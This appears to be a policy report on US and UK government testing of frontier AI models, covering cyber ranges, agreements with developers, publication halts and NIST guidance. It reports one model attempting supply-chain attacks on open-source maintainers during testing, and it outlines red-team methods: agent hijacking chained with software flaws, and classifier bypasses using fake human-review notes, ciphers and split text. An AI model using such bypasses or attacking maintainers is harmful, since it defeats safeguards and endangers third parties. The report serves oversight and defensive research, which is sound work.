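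The findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks. It answered more of the sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that the centre tried. These tests used only prompts. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, so good safeguards offer much less protection than they do in a hosted model.

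Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the centre and UK AISI published results on its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the flaws.

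The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated company network) that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take more work and knowledge than earlier ones, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the job.

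The institutes published their assessment within a week, which is impressive, but it shows signs of haste. They had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, compared with 21.4% in the centre's own earlier assessment, and did not explain the difference.

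### Criticisms of the reports on Chinese models

The most common complaint is that the reports are political. In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used a test result to tell customers not to buy foreign products, saying the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the report's phrase "adversary AI".

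The later reports are better evidence of the staff's independence. They contain no statement from the secretary and include findings that do not suit him. In 2025 the centre found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking did not help American competitors either. Bias in the choice of tests is harder to rule out, because the government decides which Chinese narratives to look for and has published no equivalent test of American ones.

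The choice of comparison models affects the claims about cost most. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the centre excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is reasonable, and the two models' overall ratings were close, but which one is cheaper still depends on how people use them. DeepSeek charges over twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for input already stored, so it would tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same files many times. The centre also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the result provides little evidence about the cost of harder work.

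Critics can also object that the centre tests downloaded models instead of the developers' hosted services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the centre ran DeepSeek's models itself in 2025. The centre also ran GLM-5.2 itself. In that assessment's security comparison, the American models had their filters on, while the Chinese models had no added filters. A hosted Chinese service might have done better, and the centre acknowledges that results from such services could differ, especially on security.

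The centre replies that a company running an open model on its own servers would run it this way. That is a good answer for American businesses, many of which prefer to keep their data away from China, but it does not support a general claim that Chinese products are less secure than American ones. Running the models itself also lets the centre keep its unpublished questions from the developers.

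The most serious dispute is over whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a widening gap, while an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. The Decoder also suspected a political agenda. Independent evidence supports the centre's finding that Chinese models are behind. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations have consistently found them behind over the past year. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

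*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at only about 3%. A percentage gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics test where both scored near the maximum, and 34 points behind on PortBench.

The gap also changes whenever a developer releases a new model. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on an independent index in July and ninth by mid-September. A policy that relies on an eight-month American lead should therefore use a more recent estimate than one from the previous spring.

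### Earlier work on American models

The centre's first published tests of American models were joint pre-deployment tests with UK AISI in late 2024. NIST lists two, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1, both far weaker than current models. The two reports still matter as a precedent because they show that the government can examine an American model before release and then publish its findings.

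The centre's work on hijacked agents has stayed relevant for longer. After its first experiments in January 2025, the centre helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 frontier models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

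The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but seldom the other way round. A developer that tests its model only against old, publicly known attacks may therefore think it is safer than it is. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted all the public attacks but failed against some that an automated system had designed for it.

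UK AISI and several frontier developers took part in the analysis, and a private company ran the competition. The centre contributed methods and received data for its future tests. The government has worked mainly as a partner in this field, where others can also find the problem.

### UK AISI's tests in 2026

UK AISI has published more about the hacking ability of American models than the centre has. In April it reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones. UK AISI reported that in later tests a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

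In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster forecast, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

In July UK AISI published what it called its first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of about four months on individual hacking tasks and seven on The Last Ones. The four-month figure matches the centre's estimate for GLM-5.2. This agreement is reassuring because the British institute has no American industry to promote, although the two institutes share methods. UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed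 models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

Its hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing secret commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

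Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful attack on the range by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

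Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and OpenAI had disabled the models' safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

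Other features made the result an underestimate, since the models might have done better with better tools, a larger budget or a human partner. UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Most tests of ability also give only a minimum, because a success proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, while a failure may mean only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

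### What government tests add

GPT-6 Astra had shown signs of being dangerous before Zero Energy. In September OpenAI had placed the model in its own "Critical" category for hacking, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model's success rate on realistic hacking challenges was 63% at the easiest level, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% at the second hardest, compared with 17%. Neither model solved a challenge at the hardest level.

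The British test added a measurement of a complete attack on a hardened network, and the institute explained in detail how far the result applied to real networks. The National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their defences. A private tester can publish a similar score but lacks a national security agency's authority to give that advice.

Independent tests can also examine behaviour that a developer's statistics leave out, since a model can behave better on average and still do something alarming in a situation its developer did not test. In one simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, down from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate simulation, UK AISI found that Astra tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

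The time allowed for testing affects what a government can find. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute chose automated tests partly because it often has only a short period with a model before release. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they favour skills that a computer can mark. It is much harder to test whether a model would help a hostile scientist over several months. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right.

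The centre's published work makes a good case for government testing of Chinese models. The centre corrected two developers' flattering accounts of their products, found censorship that varied by language and warned which models were easy to hijack. Its estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones overall make a weaker case, because independent groups also estimate the lag and the result depends on the choice of benchmarks.

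Most of the public evidence on new American models comes from Britain. The centre may have found flaws that Anthropic, OpenAI and their private testers missed, but its published tests aren't enough to tell. The answer depends on what the centre tells the companies in private and how they respond.

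## What companies agree to share and what the public sees

The centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer hands it over, so the terms of its voluntary agreements limit what its staff can find. When the centre finds a serious flaw, the developer may repair it within a day, and its customers may never learn that the flaw existed.

### What the agreements contain

NIST has announced agreements with five frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Outsiders know the terms mainly from NIST's short announcements.

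The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The two sides would research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI.

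The centre later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. NIST's announcements do not list the changes, but they suggest a new purpose. NIST presented the agreements as research on AI safety in 2024, whereas its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, emphasises national security and international competition.

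In its May announcement, NIST said that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. NIST was describing the centre's agreements in general, so the renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic probably have similar terms.

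| Term | As announced in 2024 | As announced in May 2026 | What the announcements leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards | Who decides which models to hand over, and whether those for internal use count |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Often reduced or removed | Whether a developer may refuse to remove them |
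| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | How long before release the testing starts |
| Confidentiality | Not mentioned | Classified testing possible | Whether a developer can see, delay or veto a published report |
| Feedback | Suggested safety improvements, with UK AISI | Shared information and "voluntary product improvements" | Whether a developer must reply |
| Exit | Not legally binding | Not mentioned | How much notice to give, and what happens to models and data that the centre holds |

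The lack of a stated minimum testing time is a serious gap. A developer could hand over a model two days before release, and this would still fit NIST's description. CAISI's staff could run automated tests in that time, but they could hardly develop a new kind of attack, report it and check the developer's fix. The June 2026 order doesn't solve this, because its 30-day period is a maximum and applies only to covered frontier models.

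The UK government has published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which is voluntary and not legally binding. It provides for the two sides to share technical information about capabilities and security risks. It also states that the arrangement does not prejudice future procurement decisions, which helps to answer the suspicion that a company might cooperate to win contracts. The memorandum is general and leaves the details of model access to UK AISI's separate partnership with OpenAI, but it shows that a government can publish the outline of such an arrangement without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

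### Developers without an announced agreement

Meta is the most important American developer missing from NIST's announcements. It has signed the White House Accord and agreed to the government's secret August framework, so officials may see its models through those. But the centre's agreements also cover research and tests after release, which would be valuable for Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an outside system during the summer. Nvidia, which also signed the Accord, is missing too, although it is better known for its chips than its models.

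Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also absent. The centre can test their open models without permission, but it lacks early access and the developers' cooperation. This limited what UK AISI and CAISI could test on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's files.

### The flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The best public evidence that private testing improves products comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Early access helped the centre's staff understand how the system worked before they attacked the released version.

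The staff found two new software flaws. At first these seemed useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. But when the staff combined the flaws with agent hijacking, the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Someone who had logged in to an email account through the agent, for example, might have exposed the whole mailbox.

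The centre immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. A tester who tried only known jailbreaks would have missed it, because the attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI. The staff seem to have found it after the product's release, so their continued access was as useful as their access before release.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules, or how it trained its filters. For these tests, OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some of their guardrails, let them read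 the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. US and UK government testers got harmful material past an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. They also hid requests in ciphers, or split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless on their own. One universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a simple patch would have left similar attacks open.

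Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full, and documents explaining how its safeguards worked and where it knew they were weak. It also let them see the filters' scores in real time. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a filter blocked a request, but a tester who can see the score can tell whether a change of wording brought the attack closer to success, and so can improve the attack much faster. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its work with both companies benefited from tools and details that are not public.

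Two competing companies gave officials information about their own weaknesses although no law forced them to, which supports the view that the centre should be a voluntary partner. But Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its faults) without saying which institute found what, so its account is stronger evidence for the value of government testing than for the value of the centre in particular.

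The companies also wrote both accounts themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the improvements to the centre's research with UK AISI, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The companies had little reason to invent flaws but more reason to leave out embarrassing ones, and neither mentions any advice that it rejected. Anthropic did admit that it was still using one recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

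### What the 2026 system cards credit

A developer writes its own system card, so it decides which outside findings to include. In July 2026 Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

The British half of this claim has support. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reports in its card that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and that OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release. The half about the centre rests on Transformer's reading of the cards. Even if that reading is right, it concerns vulnerabilities, and companies may credit outsiders in their cards for other work. Anthropic, for example, cites tests by the non-profit METR to support its conclusion that the model remained well below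 its human engineers at automating AI research.

The claim would also be wrong for some 2026 cards. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on hacking evaluations by the centre, UK AISI and the private company Irregular. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names the centre, UK AISI and METR as outside evaluators of the company's models but does not report their findings.

The centre may be missing from the later cards because it found nothing that the others had missed, because its findings are classified, or because its tests came too late. Transformer says the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline in June, by which time the card may already have been finished. The absence of a credit is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, but without one, readers of the cards cannot tell what the centre contributed.

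UK AISI's work is easier to judge because the institute publishes some of it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one result, a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. Readers can compare such a finding with the developer's own description of its safeguards.

### Altman's accounts of GPT-5.6 and Astra

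OpenAI's Sam Altman has spoken publicly about two government reviews, including that of GPT-5.6. In July 2026 he told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" to the model during its review, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He said that when officials found something they disliked, OpenAI either agreed to fix it or argued that the model was behaving as it should. He also called the government's technical ability impressive.

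Altman's account is valuable because it includes disagreement, which the 2025 accounts left out. But he did not list the changes or say which requests OpenAI had refused. He thanked cabinet members without naming the centre, so it is unclear how many of the findings came from its staff.

He revealed even less about Astra, which OpenAI submitted for review in the late summer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the review was voluntary and quotes him as saying, "But we of course did it." He called the process productive, but the published reports of his interview don't mention any flaws that officials found or changes that OpenAI made.

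CBS News points out that neither the administration nor a company has to publish the results of a review. The public learned about this one because Altman chose to mention it. Three months later, UK AISI published its detailed Zero Energy report on the same model, but the US government has not published its own findings.

### The removed page and the halt in publication

NIST's announcement of the three new agreements was online for less than a week. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that by 11 May the link led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". It later led to the centre's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately commented.

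In June, unnamed sources said that White House officials had told the centre to take the announcement down while the officials finished the June 2026 order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The article does not say that the agreements ended. If the sources are right, the officials had the centre remove a public record of agreements that probably still existed, because it did not suit the timing of a new policy.

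The same article reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models and share its work with other agencies.

The halt was partial. The centre and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and NIST has continued to publish the centre's draft guidance. The halt had a limited effect on reporting about American models, because the centre had published little about them since its joint reports with UK AISI in late 2024. It may have mainly affected the reports on Chinese models, which had been the centre's most regular publications.

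The halt also seems to have continued after its stated reason no longer applied. The administration finished the August framework on time, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials could reply that putting the order into effect includes running the first reviews, but then the halt would have no obvious end.

### What Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to protect critical systems. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts American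 businesses to unsafe Chinese models.

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. Their letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is mainly about restrictions on models, but several of its questions concern disclosure. The senators asked which standards officials apply, what part the centre plays, whether independent experts can help with benchmarking, and how the government protects confidential business information. They also asked what the legal basis is for any changes that officials demand from a developer, even informally, and how officials record those changes. A good answer would show which changes to GPT-5.6 the government had asked for. The senators gave the officials 30 days to reply and allowed for a classified annex.

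Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the specific reasons for removing the page and blocking the reports, in a letter dated 13 August that requested an answer by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the centre's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda, although the administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment fits his description, since it deals only with hacking, whereas the centre's report on an earlier Kimi model measured how often that model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points.

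None of the three letters appears to have received a public answer. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House sent a general statement about American leadership but did not answer specific questions. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Around the end of October, the administration nevertheless declined to hand over key documents about the testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came from Cairncross's office.

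### Reasons for keeping findings confidential

The most obvious reason for keeping findings private is security. If the centre had described the ChatGPT Agent attack before OpenAI fixed it, criminals could have copied it. But OpenAI fixed the flaw in one business day and published an outline of the attack within about two months. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately and describe it publicly once users are safe. The case supports delaying publication and leaving out the exact steps, but not withholding the findings permanently.

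Some flaws are harder to repair. A jailbreak may reveal a weakness that many models share, and blocking one version may leave others open. Officials may also worry that attackers will use a report on models' hacking ability to choose a model. That concern makes some sense for an unreleased model, but developers already publish such scores in their system cards, as does UK AISI. It makes even less sense for the removed page, which described the testing only in general terms and gave no results.

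Trade secrets are a stronger reason for not publishing. Anthropic gave testers the design of its safeguards and a record of their known weaknesses, which would help competitors and attackers. A published evaluation of an unreleased model could also expose a company's plans. However, the centre can publish its findings without disclosing the confidential material it received. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published findings this way in 2025. Trade secrets do not explain the halt in reports on open Chinese models, because the centre can test those without confidential help from their developers.

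One argument for confidentiality is that companies will show testers less if they expect the findings to be published. The access companies gave in 2025 is consistent with this, but UK AISI is a strong counterexample. It publishes unflattering results about American models, and OpenAI still turned off Astra's safeguards for the institute's tests. This shows that regular publication and deep access can go together. It does not prove that full publication is harmless, because UK AISI may hold back its most sensitive findings and companies may see its reports in advance.

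### Reasons for publishing

Publication lets other people check the work and makes the centre's own mistakes easier to find. Altman's statement about GPT-5.6 may be accurate, but nobody outside the company and the government can confirm that the changes were substantial. By contrast, a reader of the centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro can see the benchmarks, compare them with the developer's claims and object to the choice of tests, as critics did.

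Public reports need to explain how the staff examined an agent's steps, as well as giving a verdict. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in a fuller version of the same ABC News story, explains that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which an evaluator will miss by looking only at the result. Full transcripts could contain working attacks, so the centre would have to withhold some of them, but it could publish its methods and the number of failures.

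Private firms also test frontier models, but developers can restrict those firms' access or stop using them. A government report gives the public a useful second opinion only if the developer doesn't control whether it is published. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained", and that this was not happening.

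The five senators argue on commercial grounds that if customers cannot predict when the government will restrict an American model, some will choose a Chinese one that they can download and keep. Publishing test results would only partly solve this, because customers also need to know what officials will do about a bad result.

Published reports can also mislead. Readers may take a favourable report as a government guarantee, although testers with limited time can easily miss a flaw. The centre's staff might soften their public reports to keep a company's cooperation. Both risks are smaller if each report states how long the staff had access to the model, which safeguards were off and what they did not test.

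The centre could meet most of these concerns by publishing in stages. It could release its agreements now, with any sensitive passages removed, and name the models it has tested once they are on the market. It could publish a summary of the flaws after the developer has had a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair them, and note any that remain. Classified results would go to the congressional intelligence committees. But the centre cannot adopt such a policy alone while White House officials decide what it may publish.

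## How voluntary AI standards are written and how they gain force

The centre's technical guidance is voluntary, so it matters only if developers choose to adopt it or if a more powerful organisation, such as a large buyer or a legislature, gives them a reason to.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report commissioned by NIST, uses the international definition of a standard: a set of rules or guidelines for repeated use that a recognised body has approved by consensus. The word is often used more loosely, but by this definition most of the centre's publications are guidance rather than standards. In the United States, private organisations lead the writing of standards, and the government contributes research, drafts and experts. The main international committee on AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization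 (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

### From first question to finished standard

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information, or workshop | NIST staff ask which problems need guidance and what people already do about them | Companies, researchers, advocacy groups, other agencies | About 400 submissions on the security of AI agents in early 2026 |
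| Public draft | NIST publishes a text and takes comments, often for 60 days or more | Anyone | Guidance on automated evaluations, January to March 2026 |
| Final guidance | Staff revise the text, sometimes after a further draft | NIST decides | Guidance on misuse reached a second draft in January 2025 |
| Adoption | A standards organisation debates, amends and approves its own text | The organisation's members, including company experts | NIST is preparing two texts to submit |

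The last stage is slow because the members of a standards organisation have to agree. NIST is trying to shorten it with "zero drafts", thorough preliminary texts that it writes with public input and then hands over to such an organisation. It chose AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets as its first two topics. NIST took comments on an outline of the testing draft until 12 September 2025, and intends the text to fit with ISO and IEC standards. Six months later, NIST still listed writing the full drafts as a next step.

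Guidance can appear faster when it is urgently needed. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, five months after a NIST workshop on AI incidents, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### NIST's guidance on automated evaluations

Developers, leaderboards and researchers report AI test results in incompatible formats, and often leave out details that a reader would need to compare them. The centre's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, addresses this problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems, and draws on the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers.

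The draft contains nine practices in three groups: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and adds more specific instructions. Together, the two documents show what a careful tester would do.

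Suppose a hospital group hires a testing firm to find out which of two models better answers nurses' questions about drug doses. The firm first writes down exactly what it will measure, since "medical knowledge" is too vague to test. It then looks for a benchmark that matches. It reads some of the questions, checks that current models don't all score near the maximum, and considers whether the models may have trained on the answers.

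Next the firm designs the protocol, which covers the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and how answers are marked. It must mark both models the same way. Whether it should also give them the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. If the hospital wants to know the most each model can do, the firm should look for the prompt that works best for each.

A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises, and then reports that score, has fitted the prompt to those particular questions, which can make the result unreliable. The international guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, the firm might use 4 to explore how the models behave, 146 to improve the prompts, and the remaining 50 only once, for the final score.

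The firm runs a small trial before the full test and keeps complete logs, including the model version and hosting company. It reads the transcripts of failed runs, because a model may have misunderstood an instruction or refused a harmless question. It also compares its scores with published ones, since a faulty installation can lower a model's scores.

The analysis has to account for two sources of chance. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and a different set of questions might have suited it better or worse. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, a simple estimate of the 95% margin of error is:

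margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If one model scores 70% on the 50 final questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. If the other scores 62%, the hospital still has little evidence about which is better. With 500 questions, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. In a companion paper, AI 800-3, NIST proposes a more elaborate statistical method that often measures the uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrates it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

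Finally, the firm shares its methods and data, and limits its claims to what it tested. It could report that a model answered 70% of these questions correctly, give or take 13 points, but not that the model is safe for patients.

### What outsiders asked NIST to change

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that the draft measures too little, because benchmarks focus almost entirely on accuracy and neglect reliability. Two agents could have the same accuracy, each completing 70 of 100 tasks, but differ in reliability. If one always fails the same 30, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails a different 30 each time, its owner can't rely on it for anything important.

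The researchers tested 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these results preliminary. They asked NIST to have evaluators repeat every task several times, reword the instructions, and report how serious the worst failures were. NIST's draft already mentions repeated trials and worst-case behaviour, but it presents repeated trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers' recommendations are better for agents that can spend money or delete files.

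The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined 17 other organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, in asking for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks in fields such as housing and lending. They face an unsympathetic administration, whose AI Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its older risk framework.

Outsiders may never learn how much the comments on AI 800-2 influenced its text. The centre said it didn't plan to publish them, although they may be subject to disclosure, so the public mainly knows about the ones that commenters posted themselves. NIST's zero-draft project has a better rule, which makes submissions part of the public record. The international guide still cited the initial draft of AI 800-2 in July, almost four months after comments closed.

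The centre has moved on to other kinds of evaluation, as it said in January it would. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft on uplift tests, appeared in November. These tests matter more than multiple-choice exams for assessing biological weapons risk, because they can show whether a model helps someone do the work.

### The risk framework and the misuse guidance

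NIST published its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, before the centre existed. It is a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it groups their work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank could use it to decide who is responsible for a lending model, whom the model might harm, how to measure the harm and what to do about it. The framework gives little guidance on how to test a frontier model for hacking ability, but its breadth makes it easy for lawmakers to cite. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised version as still to come.

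The guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, is closer to the centre's present work. It is for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, and covers the risk that people will deliberately use them to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and the administration changed in the meantime. Documents that depend on executive support can stall without anybody formally withdrawing them, and NIST's March 2026 overview of the centre's evaluation guidelines lists AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not the misuse guidance.

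### Standards for AI agents

On 17 February 2026 the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Agents can now work for hours, write code, manage email and shop, but they have to connect to systems that other companies built. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. The centre runs it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other agencies.

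The laboratory has produced the clearest result so far. Its February concept paper on how agents should identify themselves drew over 600 responses, and on 27 October the laboratory published ten principles based partly on those responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent that books travel for an employee, for example, would have its own identity instead of borrowing the employee's password. Its access to the travel account would be limited and temporary, a person would approve high-stakes transactions, and a log that the agent cannot alter would record its actions.

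These principles would limit the damage from agent hijacking. An attacker who hid instructions on a hotel's website might still mislead the agent, but could not use it to read the employee's medical records. NIST admits that existing technology and standards don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations next, then a detailed practice guide that companies could follow step by step.

### The renamed consortium

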